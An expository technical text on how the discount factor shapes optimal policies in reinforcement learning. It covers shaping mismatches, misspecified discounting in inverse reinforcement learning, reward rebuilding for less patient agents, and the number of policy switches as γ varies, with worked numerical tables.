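Suppose an agent in a state with potential 10 can either stay there forever or finish. Finishing gives a reward of 1 and leads to a final state with potential 0. Staying gives no reward, so without shaping the agent should finish at every γ.

With shaping, finishing earns 1 − 10 = −9 for any β, because the final potential is zero. Each step of staying earns 10β − 10, so staying forever is worth 100(β − 1) at γ = 0.9.

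| β | Stay forever | Finish now | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −20 | −9 | finish |
| 0.9 | −10 | −9 | finish |
| 0.91 | −9 | −9 | both |
| 0.95 | −5 | −9 | stay |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | stay |

When β is 0.9, shaping gives the agent no reason to wait. When β is 1, standing still earns a shaping reward of 0, so the agent can put off the final deduction of 10 without penalty and never finishes.

This is the choice between a living reward and a terminal reward again. The mismatch pays 10(β − γ) per step, and finishing pays 1. For a finishing reward R and a potential Φ, the agent stays forever when

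β > γ + (1 − γ)R/Φ.

The margin by which β must exceed γ to trap the agent shrinks as γ or the potential increases. At γ = 0.99, a β above 0.991 traps the agent if the potential is 10, and a β above 0.9901 traps it if the potential is 100.

A β that is too low can make an agent finish too early. Suppose staying pays 1 per step, finishing pays 5, and γ is 0.9. Without shaping, staying is worth 10, so the agent should stay. With a potential of 10 and β = 0.8, the mismatch between β and γ subtracts 1 per step, which cancels the reward for staying, so the agent finishes. The agent switches from staying to finishing when β drops below 0.85.

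If every potential lies between 0 and M, the mismatch changes the difference between two policies' values by at most |β − γ|M/(1 − γ). A policy that leads all others by more than this stays optimal. In the first example, the best policy leads by 1 and M is 10, so β can exceed γ by up to 0.01, as the table shows.

### Inferring rewards from behavior

A similar mismatch can arise when people infer rewards instead of designing them. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm takes an observed policy and searches for a reward function that explains it. Researchers use this to copy experts and to find out what a person or an animal wants. The algorithm needs a model of how rewards lead to behavior, which usually includes a discount factor.

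In the left-or-right problem, an agent with γ = 0.4 goes left. An observer who knows that going left gives 1 but assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that going right gives at most 1.11, when it really gives 2.

If the observer then trains an agent with γ = 0.9 on the inferred rewards in the same environment, going left is optimal for that agent too, because the wrong rewards and the wrong γ compensate for each other. The mistake matters more if the observer wants to know what the first agent values, or uses the inferred rewards in another environment.

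Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who assumes the wrong γ is not guaranteed to infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The result covers any behavioral model whose predictions don't change under potential-based shaping with the model's own γ. This includes the three most common models, which assume respectively that the agent acts optimally, that it chooses better actions more often, and that it seeks both reward and randomness in its actions. The result holds in every environment except those where actions have no effect on the next state.

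### Why a small error in γ can matter

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains the problem with three states. The agent starts in s₀ and can go to s₂ directly or through s₁. Whatever the original rewards are, the example adds γ₁x to the reward for moving from s₀ to s₁ and subtracts x from the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂. At γ₁ the two changes cancel, so an observer who assumes γ₁ can't distinguish the new rewards from the old ones. At another discount factor γ₂, the value of the route through s₁ changes by (γ₁ − γ₂)x. This is the mismatch formula for a potential of x in s₁ and 0 elsewhere.

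Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the agent's γ is 0.89. The direct route gives a reward of 1, and the route through s₁ originally gives 0 and then 2.

| x | First move through s₁ | Second move | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −900 | 1,002 | 1.8 | −8.22 |
| −100 | −90 | 102 | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 900 | −998 | 1.8 | 11.78 |

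If the agent's true rewards are −90 and 102, it takes the direct route, which is worth 1 to it, because the route through s₁ is worth only 0.78. The observer calculates that the route through s₁ is worth 1.8 under these rewards, concludes that an agent with them would take it, and so rules out the true rewards.

To measure how wrong an inferred reward function can be, Skalse and Abate use a distance from 0 to 1. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and close to 0.5 for almost all pairs. The worst-case harm from optimizing one reward function instead of the other is small only if the distance between them is small.

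They prove that if the assumed γ is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. That guarantee is very weak, because an algorithm that ignored the behavior and inferred a reward of zero everywhere would always be within 0.5 of the truth.

The reward functions in the rows for x = −1,000 and x = 1,000 explain the 0.5. The observer can't tell them apart, but they rank the two routes in opposite orders at the agent's actual γ, so the distance between them is 1. The true reward function must be at least 0.5 from one of them, and the algorithm could choose that one because the observed behavior doesn't rule it out.

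### How much the worst case tells us

In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would lead to similar policies, and left the question to later work. The 2024 theorem shows that a nearly correct γ doesn't guarantee similar policies for every reward function, but it doesn't show that large errors are common.

In the table, an error of 0.01 in γ reverses the choice only if x is below −78. The route through s₁ then begins with a penalty of more than 70 and ends with a reward of more than 80, although together they are worth less than 2. An observer who knew that no reward was larger than 10 could exclude such cases. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible reward functions, but point out that this helps only if the set still contains the true one.

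Their earlier paper gives the example of a reward for a single transition and 0 for all others. Shaping can't turn one such reward function into another, so the proof no longer applies. The paper adds that the discount factor then has no effect on which policies are optimal. That is true if the outcome of every move is certain, but not in general. The optimal choice between a sure arrival in 10 steps and a gamble on arriving in 1 or 25 steps changes at a discount factor of about 0.957, even if both routes end with the same rewarded move.

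Mistakes about how random the agent's choices are matter much less. In the model where the agent chooses better actions more often, one parameter sets how strongly it favors them. An observer can get this parameter completely wrong and still infer rewards that rank all policies correctly.

Finding the correct γ is hard, however. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that designers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. It can also be difficult to tell afterward which γ produced a policy, and published estimates of people's discount rates cover a fairly wide range.

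Even an observer who knows the agent's γ exactly can't safely use the inferred rewards with a different γ. If the agent's γ is 0.9, its behavior is consistent with every row of the table. A designer who picked the row with x = −1,000 and trained a new agent at γ = 0.89 would get an agent that takes the direct route, whichever row held the true rewards. Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises in every environment where actions affect the next state.

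### Behavior that no constant γ explains

The observer may also be wrong to assume a constant γ. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) consider someone who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (30). Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode. The person discounts hyperbolically, weighting rewards at successive steps by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

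At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. Someone who doesn't foresee this buys the membership and never uses it.

With these rewards, no agent with a constant γ would do that, because going home immediately gives 0 instead of −1. An observer who assumed a constant γ would have to conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for memberships. A model designed for hyperbolic discounting avoids this mistake, but Skalse and Abate find that behavior still generally doesn't provide enough information about the rewards to identify the correct optimal policy.

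### Rebuilding the rewards for a less patient agent

A designer can also use a mismatch deliberately. With the right potential, the extra reward makes an impatient agent behave like a patient one. We can use the Bellman equation to prove the result from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that suitable rewards always exist. This equation defines the optimal value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

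V(s) = the maximum over actions of E[R + γV(s′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. Suppose the agent will use γ′ instead of γ. The designer solves the equation for the original R and γ, and then gives the agent the reward

R′ = R + (γ − γ′)V(s′).

For every move, R′ + γ′V(s′) = R + γV(s′), so the same V solves the Bellman equation for R′ and γ′. If the problem is finite and γ′ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so V is also the optimal value function in the new problem. Every action has the same value as before, and the same policies are optimal.

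The added term is the mismatch formula with V as the potential, γ in place of β, and γ′ as the agent's discount factor. If the reward can depend only on the agent's current state, the designer adds (γ − γ′) times the highest expected value of the next state, which also keeps the optimal policies the same if γ′ is above 0.

In the left-or-right problem at γ = 0.9, the top state has a value of 9.47, the left state 8.53 and the right state 10.53. To make an agent with γ′ = 0.4 choose as if its γ were 0.9, the designer adds half the value of the next state to each reward.

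| Move | Original reward | Rebuilt reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top to left | 1 | 5.26 |
| Left to top | 0 | 4.74 |
| Top to right | 0 | 5.26 |
| Right to top | 2 | 6.74 |

The first moves now earn the same, and the step back from the right earns 2 more than the step back from the left, so going right is ahead by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. It was ahead by the same amount under the original rewards at γ = 0.9, where the comparison was 1.8 for right against 1 for left.

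But the formula requires V, and finding V means solving the original problem at the original γ. Someone who already has V and knows the transitions can pick the best action in each state without training an agent. The proof therefore shows that suitable rewards exist but doesn't give a practical way to find them.

The rebuilt rewards also contain predictions about one environment. Suppose the reward for the step back from the right later falls from 2 to 0.5. At γ = 0.9, going left is then better, at 1 versus 0.45 for going right. But if the rebuilt reward for that step falls by the same 1.5, the agent with γ′ = 0.4 still goes right, because the reward for entering the right state includes future reward that is no longer available. The designer would have to calculate V again.

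### Learning the new rewards

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, tried to learn suitable rewards during training. They considered tasks with a known time limit, where the designer wants the highest undiscounted total reward but the learning algorithm works better with a lower γ. In their small example, going left gives a reward of 0.5 twice, while going right gives 0 and then 2. Going right has the higher total, but an agent with γ below 1/3 goes left.

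One of their proofs uses the construction above with an original discount factor of 1. Another divides the reward at step t by γ^t, which cancels the discounting. This requires tracking the time step but not knowing any values, and it preserves the ranking of all courses of action at any γ above 0. But the agent again has to learn from distant rewards at their full weight, which the lower γ was meant to avoid.

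At γ = 0, no new reward function can preserve the whole ranking of paths. Tessler and Mannor show this with an example of three paths. Two begin with the same move and then end in rewards of 2 and −1, while the third gives a reward of 1 immediately. The third path should rank between the first two, but an agent that counts only the reward for the first move must value the first two equally.

The reward tweaking method avoids calculating V. A program compares pieces of past episodes and learns new rewards whose discounted total is higher for the piece with the higher original total. The agent trains on these rewards while the program keeps updating them.

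They first illustrated the idea in a grid where each step gives a reward of −1, or −0.5 in a puddle, until the agent reaches a goal. When γ is below about 0.7, an agent with the original rewards stays in the puddle and gets a total of −11, while the best possible total is −6.5. For this example, they calculated the new rewards from the optimal values. With these rewards and a γ below 0.7, an agent could find the best route by looking only one step ahead.

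They tested the learned version on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. With the original rewards, the agent performed best at a γ of about 0.99. At lower values it was shortsighted, and at higher values its training became unstable. Reward tweaking improved the average result at every γ tested up to 0.99, where the score rose from about 3,200 to 3,400. It didn't fix the instability at higher values.

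The evidence is limited, since each average came from five training runs. The results also varied more between runs as γ fell, because the new rewards became harder to learn. Reward tweaking needed no extra experience in the environment, but it took much more computing time. It also learned from pieces of at most 100 steps, so it had to extrapolate to the rest of the episode. The original totals can guide the new rewards only if the agent's experience includes the distant consequences that matter, so they can't help if an impatient agent never tries the better long route.

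### A guess in place of the true values

A designer who doesn't know V may still have a reasonable guess, perhaps from a handwritten rule or an earlier agent. Heuristic-guided learning, which Cheng and others proposed in 2021, lowers γ and adds a heuristic value, meaning an estimate h of how good each state is. In the formula above, h takes the place of V:

R′ = R + (γ − γ′)h(s′).

If h equals V, the agent has the same optimal policies as before. If h is zero everywhere, the agent is simply less patient. Otherwise, the result depends on how accurate h is and how far the designer lowers the discount factor from γ to γ′. If h is never wrong by more than e, the error in any policy's value is at most e(γ − γ′)/(1 − γ′). This bound grows as γ′ falls, because a less patient agent relies more on h. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 gives a bound of 0.5e, and lowering it to 0.9 gives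 0.9e.

An overly optimistic guess h of a state's value can trap the agent, just as a mismatched shaping reward can. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for no reward or finish for a reward of 1, so the current state is worth 1. The designer lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9 and sets h to zero in the final state. Each step of staying then earns 0.09h, and staying forever is worth 0.9h. With the correct h of 1, staying is worth 0.9, less than the 1 from finishing. If the designer overestimates the state's value by more than about 11%, staying is worth more than finishing, and the agent never finishes.

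## When the best policy can change with the discount factor, and how many times

For every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, and the same policies stay optimal throughout each one. Hordijk and colleagues trace this result to Smallwood and to Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962). Blackwell was mainly interested in γ = 1, which he treated as the limiting case of values below 1.

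### Why the number of switches is finite

Under a fixed policy, the values of n states satisfy n linear equations, like the three for the taxi driver. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so each value is one polynomial in γ divided by another. In the left-or-right problem, the two ratios were 1/(1 − γ²) and 2γ/(1 − γ²).

Two policies have equal value in a state when the difference between their ratios is zero, which gives a polynomial equation in γ. Unless the two values are equal at every γ, the equation has no more solutions than its degree. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) shows that the degree is at most 2n − 1 and that γ = 1 is always a solution, so there are at most 2n − 2 break-even points below 1. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* cites a slightly looser limit of 2n + 1, which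 Lippman proved in 1968.

A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and each pair of them breaks even at finitely many discount factors. Between neighboring break-even points, no pair changes order, so the best policy stays the best. A problem with ten states and two actions in each has 1,024 deterministic policies, which form 523,776 pairs.

The optimal value changes continuously with the discount factor γ, even where the best policy switches, because the old and new policies have the same value at the switch. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* gives bounds on how much the optimal value can change with γ. Someone who has solved a problem at one discount factor can use these bounds to estimate the optimal value at another without solving the problem again.

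### When a choice can depend on γ at all

In some environments, γ makes no difference whatever the rewards are. Alexander Turner gave an exact condition for environments where every move has a certain outcome and the reward depends only on the state. Suppose the agent can move to A or to B. Some choice of rewards makes the better move depend on γ exactly when one of these states, say B, leads directly to a state X that A doesn't lead to directly, and at least one of the following is true:

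- X is a third state, neither A nor B.
- A leads directly to neither A nor B.

The table describes five small diagrams. In each, arrows run from the start to A and to B. The first two columns list where the arrows from A and B lead. The agent stays in C once it gets there.

| Arrows from A | Arrows from B | Can the better move depend on γ? |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | no |
| C | C | no |
| B | A | no |
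| A | C | yes |
| C | B and C | yes |

In the first row, the agent receives the same reward forever, so the larger reward is better at any γ. In the second, both moves lead to the same future after one step. In the third, the agent alternates between the same two rewards, and starting with the larger is always better.

In the fourth row, let the rewards be 1 in A, 0 in B and 3 in C. Moving to A is worth 1/(1 − γ) and moving to B is worth 3γ/(1 − γ), so the better move changes from A to B at γ = 1/3. In the fifth row, let the rewards be 2 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C. Moving to A is worth 2, and moving to B and staying there is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the better move changes from A to B at γ = 0.5.

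An example with a reward of 1 in X, a tiny reward in A and none elsewhere shows why a third state is enough. A very impatient agent moves to A for the tiny reward, while a more patient one moves to B because X is one step from B but at least two from A.

To apply the condition to the left-or-right problem, we have to treat each step back to the top as a separate state, because the rewards belong to moves rather than states and the two steps back give 0 and 2. Otherwise, the problem seems to break the condition, because both side states lead only to the top.

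*Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* also notes that the set of optimal policies can't change at a γ where all states have the same optimal value. If the values were equal, it wouldn't matter where an action led, so the agent could take the highest immediate reward. That reward would be the same in every state, so taking it would be optimal at every γ. In the left-or-right problem at γ = 0.5, the left, top and right states are worth 0.67, 1.33 and 2.67.

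### Counting sign changes

If two courses of action each give a fixed series of rewards, we can bound how many times the better one changes as the discount factor varies, without solving an equation. We subtract one series from the other step by step and count how often the difference changes sign, ignoring zeros. These differences are the coefficients of a polynomial in the discount factor, and the preferred action can switch only at its roots. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes, and any shortfall is even. One sign change therefore gives exactly one positive root, though it may be above 1.

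The case of one sign change has a short proof that also covers infinite series. Suppose the differences are negative up to step k and positive afterward. Dividing their discounted sum by γ^k doesn't change its sign. In the divided sum, as γ rises, the weights on the losses fall or stay the same and the weights on the gains rise. The divided sum therefore increases with γ and equals zero at most once.

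The reward differences between taking a small reward now and waiting for a larger one change sign once. The same is true of an investment that costs c now and pays g at every later step. In both cases, the best choice can switch at most once as the discount factor changes.

The rule's upper limit may be far above the actual number of switches. In the problem with the hungry and thirsty agent, the compulsive policy's rewards minus the sensible policy's are −3, 4, 0, repeated forever. The signs change endlessly, but the better policy switches only once, at γ = 3/4. When both reward series repeat with the same period m, we need to count the sign changes in only one period, because the full sum is the sum for one period divided by 1 − γ^m, which is positive.

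### Two switches

The economist Paul Samuelson gave an example in 1966 in which the preferred choice changes and then changes back. Someone can pay 7 at time 1, or pay 2 at time 0 and 6 at time 2. The discounted costs are 7γ and 2 + 6γ², which are equal when

6γ² − 7γ + 2 = 0,

so γ = 1/2 or γ = 2/3.

| γ | Pay 7 at time 1 | Pay 2 at time 0 and 6 at time 2 | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.80 | 2.96 | one payment |
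| 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 | both |
| 0.6 | 4.20 | 4.16 | two payments |
| 0.667 | 4.67 | 4.67 | both |
| 0.9 | 6.30 | 6.86 | one payment |

A very impatient payer rejects the choice that requires paying 2 immediately. A very patient payer also rejects it, because its payments total 8 while the alternative's total 7. Between these extremes, the payer gains enough from postponing the payment of 6 to justify paying 2 at the start. Checking only the extreme values of γ would therefore not reveal that this choice can be cheaper.

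A constant cost per step can have the same effect. Suppose an agent chooses once between quitting, which costs 1.5 immediately, and a walk that costs 1 per step for ten steps and then gives a reward of 20. The walk's rewards minus those for quitting are 0.5, then −1 nine times, then 20. The two sign changes allow two switches, and the best choice does switch twice, at discount factors of about 0.3335 and 0.847.

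| γ | Walk | Quit | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.25 | −1.5 | walk |
| 0.6 | −2.36 | −1.5 | quit |
| 0.8 | −2.32 | −1.5 | quit |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | −1.5 | walk |

At γ = 0.2 the agent starts walking because the penalty for the first step is smaller than the penalty for quitting, and the reward of 20 has almost no weight. At γ = 0.9 it walks to get the reward. A designer who tested only these two values would see the same choice and might wrongly conclude that γ didn't matter. The rule that allows only one switch is for problems with a constant living reward and one terminal reward, so it doesn't apply here, where the two ways of ending have different terminal rewards.

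### Any number of switches

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the optimal policy can switch back and forth between two policies as many times as we like, at discount factors we choose in advance. In their construction, the agent either takes an immediate reward and stops or goes through a chain of states with one reward in each. The value of the chain is a polynomial in γ, and they choose the coefficients so that this value equals the immediate reward at each chosen discount factor.

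In one of their examples, the best policy switches at discount factors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With the rewards multiplied by 240 to make them whole numbers, the agent chooses between 240 now and a chain that gives 216, 250, −875, 1,250 and −625 on successive steps.

| γ | Chain | Immediate reward | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 233.44 | 240 | immediate reward |
| 0.3 | 240.94 | 240 | chain |
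| 0.5 | 239.44 | 240 | immediate reward |
| 0.7 | 240.94 | 240 | chain |
| 0.9 | 233.44 | 240 | immediate reward |

Even differences this small require large rewards that alternate in sign. Between the first and last switches, the two choices never differ by more than about 0.4%, so a trained agent could easily miss the difference. If the immediate reward were 242, taking it would be better at every γ and all four switches would disappear. The theorem means we can't assume in general that the optimum changes only a few times, but it doesn't show that repeated switches are common in practice.

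### Policies that are optimal at a single γ

If the immediate reward were exactly 241, the chain would equal it at γ ≈ 0.276 and γ ≈ 0.724 and be worse everywhere else. The chain would then be optimal only at those two discount factors, and the best policy would not switch at either because taking the immediate reward would still be optimal.

*Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs* (Feinberg and He, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of irregular points, the values of γ where the set of optimal policies changes. At a break point, the policies optimal just below γ differ from those optimal just above it. At a touching point, some policy is optimal at γ but not at nearby values on either side. A point can be both, and a finite MDP has only finitely many irregular points.

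Touching points matter when someone raises γ to find the policy that is best for a very patient agent. In another example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, the agent chooses among three options worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The second is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is best everywhere else, though the third ties with it at γ = 3/4. A program that solved the problem at exactly 3/4 could therefore return the third option, even though the first is optimal for every γ from 1/2 up. The lowest threshold above which the program always returns the policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1 is 3/4. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor.

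Irregular points can also slow down value iteration, a standard method that finds the best first action with one step left, then with two, and so on. After finitely many rounds, it produces only policies that are optimal for the endless problem, but Feinberg and He describe cases where the number of rounds needed can be arbitrarily large near an irregular point.

Suppose the owner of the machine that earns 1 per step can sell it for 10 now or never. The break-even γ is still 0.9, but with n steps left, keeping the machine is worth only (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, that is more than 10 if at least 14 steps are left. The minimum rises to 25 steps at γ = 0.91, 45 at 0.901, and 66 at 0.9001. Feinberg and He suggest that changing γ slightly may help if the calculation converges slowly.

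### Computing all the intervals

Comparing every pair of policies quickly becomes impractical. The procedure in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* avoids these comparisons because the optimal policies on either side of a switch need to differ in only one state. If two states change their best actions at the same γ, we can treat this as two switches separated by an interval of zero length.

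At each stage, a program therefore compares the current policy only with policies that differ from it in one action. In a problem with ten states and two actions in each, it makes 10 comparisons instead of 1,023. The taxi driver's three switches were found this way.

Hordijk and colleagues turn the search into a form of linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The entries in their calculation are ratios of polynomials in the interest rate instead of ordinary numbers. The procedure has four steps:

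1. Start at γ = 0, where the interest rate is infinite, and choose the action with the highest immediate reward in each state.
2. For every other action, calculate the loss from taking it once, as a function of the interest rate.
3. Lower the interest rate until one of these losses reaches zero. This is the next switch.
4. Replace the action in that state, and repeat until the interest rate reaches zero.

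They find the switch in step 3 using Sturm's theorem, which counts the real roots of a polynomial in an interval. The program can keep halving the interval that contains the root until it is as narrow as required. Hordijk and colleagues' method can establish which policy stays optimal all the way to 1. They point out that Smallwood's method can't, because it covers only a range whose upper end is fixed below 1.

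The polynomials make even moderate problems require a lot of computation. For Howard's problem of when to replace a car, the calculation has 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. Hordijk and colleagues thought a mainframe could probably handle it. In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no available program for the method.

If only the most patient policy matters, Grand-Clément and Petrik propose solving the problem once, at a γ above a calculated upper bound on the last switch. Like the bound from Ayoub and colleagues, this one is very cautious. For the left-or-right problem, it is about 1.3 × 10^(−18) below 1, although the only switch is at 0.5. They also show that the last switch can be as close to 1 as we like even with two states and two actions, so no bound can depend on the number of states and actions alone. For example, by the living-reward rule, the choice between a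 reward of 1 per step forever and a terminal reward of T switches at γ = 1 − 1/T.

### Working back from choices to γ

If we know an agent's rewards and environment, we can use the same intervals to infer its γ from its behavior. *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) starts from a complete policy and assumes it is optimal at some unknown γ. The algorithm compares this policy with every policy that differs from it in one action, finds the discount factors where the two have equal value, and keeps those where the observed policy is optimal. It then tests a point in each interval between them.

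Knowing an agent's optimal policy usually narrows its discount factor γ only to a range. A taxi driver who cruises in A and uses the stands in B and C has a γ between about 0.52 and 0.79. If the best policy switches twice as γ increases, the same policy can be optimal in two separate ranges. An agent that chooses the ten-step walk has a γ below about 0.3335 or above about 0.847, so its choice is consistent with either extreme impatience or considerable patience.

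Choices in different environments can narrow the range of γ that fits an agent's behavior. Suppose the same agent goes right in the left-or-right problem, takes the printer loop, and makes the single payment of 7 in Samuelson's example. The first choice requires a γ of at least 1/2, the second requires a γ of at most about 0.803, and the third excludes values between 1/2 and 2/3. Together they leave the range from 2/3 to about 0.803, plus exactly 1/2, where the agent would be indifferent in the first and third problems.

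Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues tested this on simulated agents with γ = 0.9. The rewards and transition probabilities changed over 20 stages, and the agents used an optimal policy at each stage.

| States | Actions | Inferred range of γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 to 0.90 |

The test was idealized because the algorithm had the rewards, the transition probabilities and the complete policy. A trained agent's policy may be only close to optimal, so Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues also look for every γ at which the observed policy achieves at least a chosen fraction of the optimal value. That range can extend far beyond the γ values at which the policy is optimal. For example, a driver who cruises in A and uses the other two stands loses only about 1% of the optimal value at γ = 0.833, so an observer who allows for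 a 2% loss can't rule out that γ.

### A changed optimum or a changed learning process

When two agents trained with different discount factors behave differently, we can test each policy under both values of γ. To do this, we can run both policies from the same starting states, record the original rewards without shaping, and compute each policy's discounted return with each γ. If a policy scores lower than the other at the γ it was trained with, training failed to find the optimal policy for that γ.

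The table applies the test to the robot with two loops and to a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal ten steps away. In the second task, we assume the agent trained with a discount factor of 0.8 never learned to reach the goal.

| Task | Policy after training | Score at γ = 0.8 | Score at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two loops | trained at 0.8, takes the printer loop | 3.05 | 8.01 |
| Two loops | trained at 0.9, takes the mail loop | 3.01 | 11.90 |
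| Distant goal | trained at 0.8, wanders | 0 | 0 |
| Distant goal | trained at 0.9, goes to the goal | 0.107 | 0.349 |

On the two loops, each policy scores higher at the γ it was trained with, as expected if the optimum has changed. On the distant goal, the policy trained at 0.9 scores higher at both values of γ, so the agent trained at 0.8 failed to learn.

Two policies' scores can cross without the optimal policy changing, because a third policy could beat both at both discount factors. In a small problem, we can check by calculating the optimal policy. Near a switch, the two scores are almost equal, so in a random environment it may take many runs to tell which is higher. Repeating the training several times helps separate the effect of γ from the luck of a single run.

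Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, designed experiments to separate the ways γ affects learning. They concluded that low discount factors give poor results mainly because the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, varies too much in size from one state to another. The usual explanation had been that the gap becomes too small for the agent to detect. According to a review published by NeurIPS (2019), where the paper appeared, the spread of the gaps across sampled states explained the effect of a low γ better than earlier measures did.

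The gaps between action values can be uneven, as in a corridor with a reward of 1 at the end. If a step forward leads to a value of γ^n and a step back to γ^(n+2), the gap is γ^n(1 − γ²).

| γ | Gap at n = 1 | Gap at n = 20 | Gap between logarithms, any n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.0000007 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.171 | 0.023 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.02 |

Moving forward is optimal in every row, but at γ = 0.5 the gap near the goal is about 524,000 times as large as the gap at n = 20. A neural network that estimates values to within 0.001 would choose correctly near the goal but could easily choose wrongly farther back. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant greater than 1 would enlarge every gap but leave the ratios between them unchanged.

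Taking logarithms makes the gaps equal, because ln γ^n − ln γ^(n+2) is −2 ln γ at any distance. Van Seijen and colleagues built a learning method that converts value estimates to a logarithmic scale. They proved that it converges under standard assumptions and showed in experiments that it makes lower discount factors usable when an agent has to approximate its values. In the corridor, such a method could change what an agent with γ = 0.5 learns to do, even though its rewards, γ and optimal policy stay the same.
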